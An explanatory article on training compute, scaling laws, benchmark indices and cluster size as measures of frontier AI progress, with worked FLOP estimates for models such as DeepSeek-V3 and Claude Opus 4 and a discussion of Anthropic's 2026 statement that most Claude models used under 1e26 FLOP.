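# Training compute, cluster size and FLOP counts as measures of frontier AI progress

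## How a frontier model is trained and what a scaling law says

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its parameters, and training is the arithmetic that sets them. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, where each operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run of 1e25 FLOP consists of 10 to the 25th such operations.

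People want to know how capable the best AI models are and how fast that is changing, but laboratories publish little about how they build them. Outside analysts therefore rely on indirect measures that they can find or estimate: training compute, the size of the cluster (the networked chips that did the training), the version number, the model's error at predicting text, and its benchmark scores.

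FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives its totals in petaflop/s-days, a speed multiplied by a time. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 FLOP/s sustained for one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

### From pretraining to use

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Each layer holds many parallel blocks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active on a given token, the total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) already listed one such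 model, GLaM, at 1.2 trillion parameters, and noted that these models need relatively little computation for their size.

In pretraining the model reads an enormous body of text, predicts each next token, and has its parameters nudged after every batch so that the right token would have been a little likelier. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the cost. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice that. The sum is 6, which gives the formula that nearly every outside estimate starts from:

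C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of (active) parameters and D the number of tokens. The formula leaves out the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. That part was small in 2020, when the length was 1,024 tokens. If the invented model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 6 × 1e11 × 2e13, or 1.2e25 FLOP. A cluster that sustains 4e18 FLOP/s would finish in 3 million seconds, about 35 days.

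In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers first show the model examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can grade, such as code that must pass tests, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from them takes about 6. Since one problem may require many attempts, each thousands of tokens long, writing them can take a large share of the compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives a practitioner's simplified but useful account, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

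Once the model is in use, each token it reads or writes takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 2e11 FLOP here. A model of any size has therefore used as much compute after training as in pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 60 trillion in this case. Inference compute can also improve answers. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe the simplest method, having the model write many independent solutions to a problem. The chance that at least one is right rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of their number.

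### Loss, in one sentence

Pretraining reduces an error called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. In the sentence "Snow fell all night", with each word treated as one token, a model might give "fell" a probability of 0.25 after "Snow", then give "all" 0.10 and "night" 0.50. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Here those are 1.39, 2.30 and 0.69, so the loss is 1.46. A better model might give the same three words 0.30, 0.15 and 0.60, for a loss of 1.20. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

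Raising the constant *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 1.46 gives a perplexity of about 4.3, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a guess among about four equally likely words. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so figures from two laboratories, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, are not directly comparable.

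### The formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the data and the compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the observation as simple in form: loss falls along a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The practical core of the matter, for Weng, is how to divide scarce compute between a bigger model and more data. The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

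L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pretraining. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

With compute fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, since 6ND must stay the same. Calculus shows that the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The best N therefore grows as C to the power b/(a+b), and the best D as C to the power a/(a+b). If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

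To illustrate the effect on the loss with invented values, suppose E is 1.70, a and b are both 0.30, and the two penalties are 0.30 each at 1e22 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Two penalties together | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 0.600 | 2.300 | |
| 1e23 | 0.425 | 2.125 | 0.175 |
| 1e24 | 0.301 | 2.001 | 0.124 |
| 1e25 | 0.213 | 1.913 | 0.088 |
| 1e26 | 0.151 | 1.851 | 0.062 |

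Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining loss above the floor, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. The last step in the table uses a thousand times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by about a third as much. The formula does not establish whether a fall of 0.062 is small in any sense that matters.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the argument over model size

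Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. Their formula for compute set no lower limit, though they noted that the loss must eventually level off. The formula's exponent was 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00, for example, would fall to 2.67 after one such increase and to 2.38 after two. They also found that a model's proportions hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. If proportions mattered more, it would make little sense to summarize a model by its size and compute.

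"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most new compute to train larger models. The best parameter count N grew as C to the power 0.73, where C is training compute, while the amount of data grew only as C to the power 0.27. This meant training a very large model and stopping well before it reached its lowest possible loss. Developers followed this advice with models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

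Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, found the best model size for each of nine fixed budgets, and fitted the formula above. These methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implied that Gopher was about four times too big. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on Gopher's budget of 5.76e23 FLOP. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the split. The gap was still wide, and "20 tokens per parameter"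 became the rule of thumb.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan to Kaplan's small models and learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run goes on. Kaplan had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and found three causes, which did not include the schedule: the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that needed tuning for each model size. After they corrected for these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

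In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan counted parameters at small scale. They used a loss formula from the Chinchilla study to generate artificial results for 20 models of Kaplan's sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table holds a small share of a large model's parameters but nearly all of a tiny model's. By Kaplan's formulas, a model with 2 layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it, while a model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion outside it and 80 million in it. Between those two models, Kaplan's count rises about 3,750-fold and the full count about 230-fold, so the best model size seemed to grow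 much faster than it really did.

Chinchilla's answer on how to split compute between model size and training data has held up, but some of the paper's numbers have not. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of the original data, disputes the third method's constants and their confidence intervals. That method's interval for the exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, much narrower than the second method's 0.462 to 0.534. Scaling curves are easy to misfit, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling studies, found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit. Extrapolating beyond the data is riskier still. In *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a formula combining Kaplan's and Chinchilla's, the plain Chinchilla form's error was about three times as large far outside the range of the fitted runs as inside it.

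The 20 to 1 ratio of tokens to parameters minimises loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train small models far past that ratio to make them cheap to run. The ratio also assumes a supply of new text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a fixed dataset and found that the best model size kept growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens and 1e29 FLOP, they estimate a best size of about 7,000 times Chinchilla's parameter count. This is a long extrapolation, but it favours larger models when data is fixed, contrary to the advice to train a smaller model on more data.

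### What the formula leaves out

There is no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question unclear. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu suggests a possible explanation: a model has to store many more features than it has room for, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference shrinks as the model gets wider. For now, the law is an observed regularity that may not continue to hold.

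The bigger problem in judging progress is that loss does not measure specific abilities. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text. It can fall because the model has got better at names and punctuation, or because it has learned to follow a proof, and the average does not distinguish the two. A scaling law may forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 1.85, but it does not predict which abilities the model will have at that point.

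Chinchilla shows that a small improvement in predicting text can accompany a large improvement on tasks. Its perplexity on WikiText-103, a standard text, was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 in the natural logarithm. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, so even this figure may overstate the improvement. Yet the average score on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher on a few subjects, including college mathematics, formal logic and mathematical induction, and no one could have predicted this from the scaling formula. A panel of 73 forecasters also underestimated overall progress. They had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

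Loss is still informative, and Raschka finds it striking how well it tracks the performance people perceive in real use. But the scaling law covers only improvement at predicting text, so *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) is right to resist the popular reading that a bigger model with more compute simply gets better.

### Two scales for ability

Analysts who want to measure ability itself mostly use two scales. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. At a steepness of 1, a model one unit higher should score 73 percent, and a model two units higher should score 88 percent. This puts old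 and new models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary, so GPT-5 stood at 2.7 before Epoch AI changed the scale and at 150 afterwards. The index's main weakness is that the size of the gaps between models depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Another curve that fitted the scores about as well would stretch some gaps and shrink others. The ECI is therefore a decent guide to which model is ahead but a less reliable guide to whether progress is speeding up.

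The evaluation group METR's time horizon measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. METR researcher David Rein explains the method in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People with relevant expertise attempt tasks ranging from picking out which file probably holds a password (seconds) to repairing a neural network with scrambled inputs (about eight hours). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the average, and estimates some of the longer times without a human attempt. Models then try the same tasks, and do well on short ones and badly on long ones. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In September 2025, Rein put it at about two hours for the best models and said it had doubled every seven months over the previous five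 or six years.

A two-hour horizon means that a model can do about half of METR's two-hour tasks, not half of all two-hour jobs. The tasks come overwhelmingly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because METR worries most about those fields and partly because a program can check the results. Developers also concentrate on these fields, so the measure's main weakness is that it may overstate what models can do elsewhere, an objection Rein accepts as legitimate.

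## How training compute is estimated from outside a laboratory

Most public training-compute figures for frontier models are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI keeps the main public collection, a database of over 3,700 models, and its *Estimation* explains how staff estimate figures that developers haven't published. The method depends on what the developer has disclosed. If analysts know the model's size and the amount of training text, they can calculate the number of operations. If they know only which chips ran and for how long, they can multiply the chips' speed by the running time. If the developer has disclosed neither, they can only infer the model's compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores.

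### Counting the operations

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates training compute (C) using only the number of active parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Of the 6 operations per parameter and token, 2 go into the prediction and 4 into working backwards from the error. In the backward step, one multiplication and one addition give the share of the error that belongs to the number the parameter multiplies, which the chip uses to calculate corrections for the layer below. Another multiplication and addition give the share that belongs to the parameter itself. The chip changes the parameter only once per batch of many thousands of tokens, so these changes add little to the total. Text that the developer goes through twice counts twice in D.

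Epoch AI does a longer version of this count for the 2017 Transformer, on which today's language models are based. Adding up the layers gives 3.1e8 FLOP for a prediction on one token. Multiplying by 3 for training, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The short formula, applied to all 213 million of the model's parameters, gives 9.6e18, over a third too much, because about 62 million of those parameters are embeddings, which the model looks up without doing any arithmetic. Without them the formula gives 6.8e18.

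The larger errors come from counting the wrong thing. An analyst who used a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones could be off by a factor of ten or more. Some authors also count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves the total, so Epoch AI converts their figures. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published both N and D, because there are then few other sources of error.

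### Multiplying speed by time

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, utilisation and running time. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100's rated speed is 1.25e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With a utilisation of 30 percent, the product is 8.1e21 FLOP.

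Epoch AI had to guess two of those inputs, the number format and the utilisation. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network, and typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed, so a guess of 40 percent is usually off by no more than about a third. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The paper on MedBERT, a small medical model, reports a week of training on one V100 but omits the format and whether the run used the chip's fast matrix units, which alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

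Training compute can also be estimated from what a developer spent. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 1e26 FLOP model. At an assumed $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours. If each chip runs at 40 percent of 1e15 FLOP/s, that gives about 2.2e25 FLOP. But "a few tens" could mean $20 million or $60 million, and developers pay different prices for their chips. Epoch AI concluded that the model took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4e25.

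### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its open model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The model has about 37 billion active parameters out of roughly 700 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP. Using the total parameters by mistake would give 6.2e25 FLOP, about 19 times as much.

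DeepSeek's technical report puts pretraining at 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6e9 chip-seconds, on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800's rated speed is about 9.9e14 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the chips would have performed 9.5e24 operations at full speed. The two methods agree if utilisation was 35 percent, which is well within the usual range.

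But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the same chip has twice the rated speed. Measured against that rating, utilisation was only 17 percent. Someone who knew the chip-hours and the format, but not the number of tokens, could easily have gone wrong:

| Rated speed used | Utilisation assumed | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 30% | 2.8e24 | 0.9 times |
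| BF16 | 50% | 4.7e24 | 1.4 times |
| FP8 | 30% | 5.7e24 | 1.7 times |
| FP8 | 50% | 9.5e24 | 2.9 times |

Using half as many bits per number doubles the rated speed, but it does not speed up every step of training or remove the waits for memory and network, so the usual 30 to 50 percent utilisation is a poor guide to an FP8 run. The formula also leaves out the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. This makes the count slightly low, and true utilisation was a little above 35 and 17 percent. Even the worst estimate in the table is within a factor of 3, which is good by the standards of this field.

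### Imputation from benchmark scores

For a closed model, analysts often have only its benchmark results to work from. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and plots their scores on one benchmark against the FLOP used to train them. It fits an S-shaped curve to the points and reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. It repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a published score, then takes the median of the estimates. This method produced its estimates of 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o.

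To test the curves, Epoch AI left out models with known training compute one at a time, refitted the curves and compared each estimate with the true figure. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP against a true 3.0e24. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was 2.6e25 against 3.8e25. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model that scored well for its compute, with an estimate of 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24.

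The error in the DeepSeek-V2 estimate also suggests a bias in the method. The curves describe how much compute a typical model in the reference group needed for a given score. If a developer trains four times as efficiently as that group, its model will reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, and the estimate will be four times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also did not estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and would have benefited from better algorithms. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they do extra computation before they answer, which raises their scores without increasing training compute.

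An imputed figure also cannot be used as evidence that compute improves scores, because it was calculated on that assumption. Epoch AI therefore marks these figures in its database and warns users to exclude them from any study of how compute affects scores.

Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label that corresponds to a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The interval for an estimate of 1e26 is therefore roughly 3.3e25 to 3e26 if it is labeled Confident, and 3e24 to 3e27 if it is labeled Speculative. The label reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), so it sometimes understates how well Epoch AI knows the compute. The plots in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* show Speculative points as question marks, which tend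 to be lost when people copy the charts.

### What goes into the total

Two careful analysts with the same information can still arrive at different totals, because they may disagree about what to include.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two runs with the same FLOP total can need different amounts of hardware if they use different number formats. An H100 does about 1e15 operations a second in BF16 and 2e15 in FP8, so a run of 1e26 FLOP needs about half as much chip time in FP8 as in BF16, if utilisation is equal. Newer chips are faster still in 4-bit formats. On Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of chips, the FP8 rating is 4.4 times the BF16 rating, so the difference in chip time could be larger.

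Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. This separation made little difference while post-training used little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models appeared around September 2024, and post-training compute then grew very fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months.

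Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5e25 FLOP to train. OpenAI had not disclosed how much reinforcement learning (RL) it used, so Epoch AI had to assume a range for RL compute and add it to the pretraining compute. As an illustration, suppose pretraining took 3e25 FLOP. The total would be 3.3e25 if RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and 9e25 if it used twice as much. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 5.4e25. In this example, a single figure of 5e25 would leave out a nearly threefold range, even before counting uncertainty about pretraining.

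Epoch AI judged it very likely that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. That judgment depends on a higher estimate for GPT-4.5 than the 6.4e25 FLOP in Epoch AI's earlier list of large models. By September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which took about $500 million and about 5e26 FLOP to train. A cost near $500 million suggests that GPT-4.5 took several times 6.4e25 FLOP.

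Developers also train already pretrained models on more text, which is called continued pretraining. The invented model from the previous section has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2e25 FLOP. Training it on another 5 trillion tokens would add 3e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's convention includes the compute of any base model, so the new version's total would be 1.5e25 FLOP. A developer that reported only the new training would give a figure one fifth as large. Adding up the totals of successive versions would overstate the compute used, because it would count the shared base once for each version.

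Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, is harder to account for. Suppose a larger model with 1 trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for the invented model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the writing takes 1e25 FLOP, nearly as much as the smaller model's whole pretraining. Distillation can take more compute. In one common form, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for every token, so the larger model must process all the training text too. For 20 trillion tokens, that takes 4e25 FLOP, over three times the compute of the smaller model's own pretraining. Training the larger model also took compute, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include it but does not settle the question. The problem does not arise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no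 larger or more expensive model played any part in its training.

The usual definition of training compute excludes failed and experimental runs, because Epoch AI counts only the final run. Together, the excluded runs can use much more compute than the final one. Epoch AI estimated from figures reported by The Information that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Even a $500 million final run would be only a tenth of the 2024 figure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You said that companies are putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find out which training recipes work best. A new model's training compute may therefore fall even as the total compute used to develop it grows, which Epoch AI thinks happened with GPT-5.

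### Epoch AI's trend and its weak points

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP.

The long-run growth rate is fairly certain. At that rate, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, so an error of a factor of 2 or 3 in one estimate hardly changes the trend. Recent estimates are much less certain because the companies with the best models have stopped publishing the necessary figures. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Epoch rates nine of them as high-precision. Those nine come from ByteDance, Zhipu, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and xAI, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight entries, including o1, o3 and Gemini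 2.5 Pro, have no figure, only a judgement that the model probably passed 1e25 FLOP.

The training compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are all imputed. When Epoch AI studied Chinese compute trends in early 2025, it used imputed figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had kept these figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most, but it included them in the analysis because it thought that omitting such important models would give a worse estimate of the trend. That seems right, but it means that part of the recent record of compute is inferred from benchmark scores.

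The largest known training run also depends on which laboratories disclose their compute. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run of December 2026 should be near 5e27 FLOP. No run of that size is publicly known, so either a laboratory has trained such a model without publishing its compute, or growth has slowed. Epoch AI's public figures do not show which.

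The largest training runs do not necessarily produce the leading models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6e25 FLOP based on its estimate of 2.1e25 for GPT-4. The fivefold trend describes the most compute-intensive models, some of which, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals. People often quote the trend as if it described the best models.

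### A disclosure from Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, a developer released information that outside estimates could be checked against, which is rare. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, said that people commonly overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same point that day and added that many of the models had used considerably less. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Several American laws use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold.

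The statement gives an upper limit for most models without naming them, so it cannot show how far off any one estimate was. It does not cover Claude Opus 4, which is a 2025 model. Epoch AI had a Speculative estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for that model, with a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26, and the upper limit would fall inside that range. Almost nothing Anthropic might have said about a model of that class could have contradicted a Speculative estimate, because the formal interval for such an estimate spans a factor of nearly a thousand.

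More specific guesses did turn out to be wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3e26 FLOP in FP8. He revised this estimate in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The compute in the table is calculated from his other figures using the formula 6 × N × D.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
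|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware, in H100s | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

Nesov's correction cut the estimate of Anthropic's training compute by a factor of four. Only a factor of two comes from a lower estimate of how much hardware Anthropic used. The other comes from changing the number format from FP8 to BF16. At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would need 87 days in FP8 to reach the earlier estimate, and 25,000 would need 84 days in BF16 to reach the revised one.

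Nesov could not just divide everything by four, because he also had to explain the price of Opus. The cost of running a model rises with its active parameters and falls with chip utilisation, which he had assumed to be 0.6 to 0.7. A model half the size would have been so cheap to run that Anthropic's profit margins made sense only if utilisation was about 0.3. He settled on utilisation near 0.4 and a model about 30 percent smaller, which keeps the cost per token about the same. This is reasonable, but other combinations of size, utilisation and margin would fit the evidence equally well. The revised figure covers only pretraining. If it is right, RL could have added at most about 2.7e25 FLOP, or 37 percent, before an Opus 4 model passed the ceiling.

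The word "most" leaves room for exceptions among the largest models. Anthropic releases its models in several sizes, so the majority could consist largely of the smaller ones. McCandlish said that some of the majority had advanced the frontier, but an Opus model that was the best available on its release would satisfy that. backslashN took the statement to cover Anthropic's frontier models in general and worried about what it meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it is consistent with the two largest lines, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 1e26 FLOP. He thinks the models below 1e26 probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. His working figure for the first Fable 5 is 3e26 FLOP in BF16. Anthropic has not confirmed or denied any of this.

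Continued pretraining further complicates these estimates. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with more training, and that Opus 5.0 may be an early stage of the run that led to Opus 5.5. If so, two releases can share most of their compute even though one is below 1e26 FLOP and the other above it.

Lowering every laboratory's estimate by the same factor would also be a mistake. IT之家 reported McCandlish as saying that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If it is right, imputation would overestimate Claude's training compute more than its rivals', for the same reason that it overestimated DeepSeek-V2's. Epoch AI had used trends in hardware prices, the length of runs and the way developers divide compute among models to project about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That projection now looks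 too high for Anthropic's share, while the other developers' shares remain unknown.

A laboratory with small training runs can still need many chips. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all consume it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nesov does not expect Anthropic to stay below 1e26 FLOP. He guesses that its next large pretraining run, which he expects in January 2027 after a voluntary delay, will take about 1.5e27 FLOP in BF16. His earlier guess for a 2027 frontier run was 6e27 FLOP in FP8.

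## What the size of a computing cluster says about the models trained on it

Forecasts like Nesov's start from what outsiders know about a developer's hardware. A developer needs chips, a building and power before it can train a model, so the hardware is often the earliest public evidence about a future model.

A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Analysts give its size in chips, H100-equivalents or gigawatts. A chip count is of little use without the chip type, since Nvidia's GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast as its older H100. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a board that carries two of these chips, so confusing boards with chips can make a count wrong by a factor of two.

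Clusters with different chips can be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on 8-bit speed, which is 1.979e15 FLOP/s for an H100. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1.299e15 FLOP/s, counts as 0.66 of an H100. The conversion ignores memory and networking.

Utilities and builders measure capacity in gigawatts, as OpenAI has done in reporting its own. An H100 draws about 700 watts by itself, or 1,275 watts with its share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds about 14 percent for network switches and other equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts per chip.

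| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210,000 |

These figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add 10 to 70 percent in Epoch AI's model, so a site with a one-gigawatt electricity supply has less than a gigawatt for computing.

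### From power to the largest feasible run

Dividing a site's power by the watts per chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that by rated speed, utilisation and running time gives the total FLOP, as in the previous section. The two cases below assume 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), 40 percent utilisation and a 90-day run on every chip.

| | 100,000 H100s | One gigawatt of GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 145 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
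| Chips | 100,000 | 478,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,210,000 |
| Rated speed | 9.9e19 FLOP/s | 1.2e21 FLOP/s |
| Speed at 40 percent utilisation | 4.0e19 FLOP/s | 4.8e20 FLOP/s |
| Total after 90 days | 3.1e26 FLOP | 3.7e27 FLOP |
| Time to reach 1e26 FLOP | 29 days | 2.4 days |

The first cluster therefore gives about 3e26 FLOP and the second about 4e27. If the gigawatt is the site's total supply, and cooling and losses add 30 percent to the computing load, the second figure falls to 2.9e27.

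Utilisation is the least certain assumption. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed only 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s, and less for reinforcement learning. At 15 percent, the H100 cluster would perform 1.2e26 FLOP in 90 days. New chips may also perform poorly at first. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* described serious reliability problems with early GB200 racks, though the firm expected the software to improve considerably within months. Training in FP8 raises the FLOP total, but by less than the doubling in rated speed suggests.

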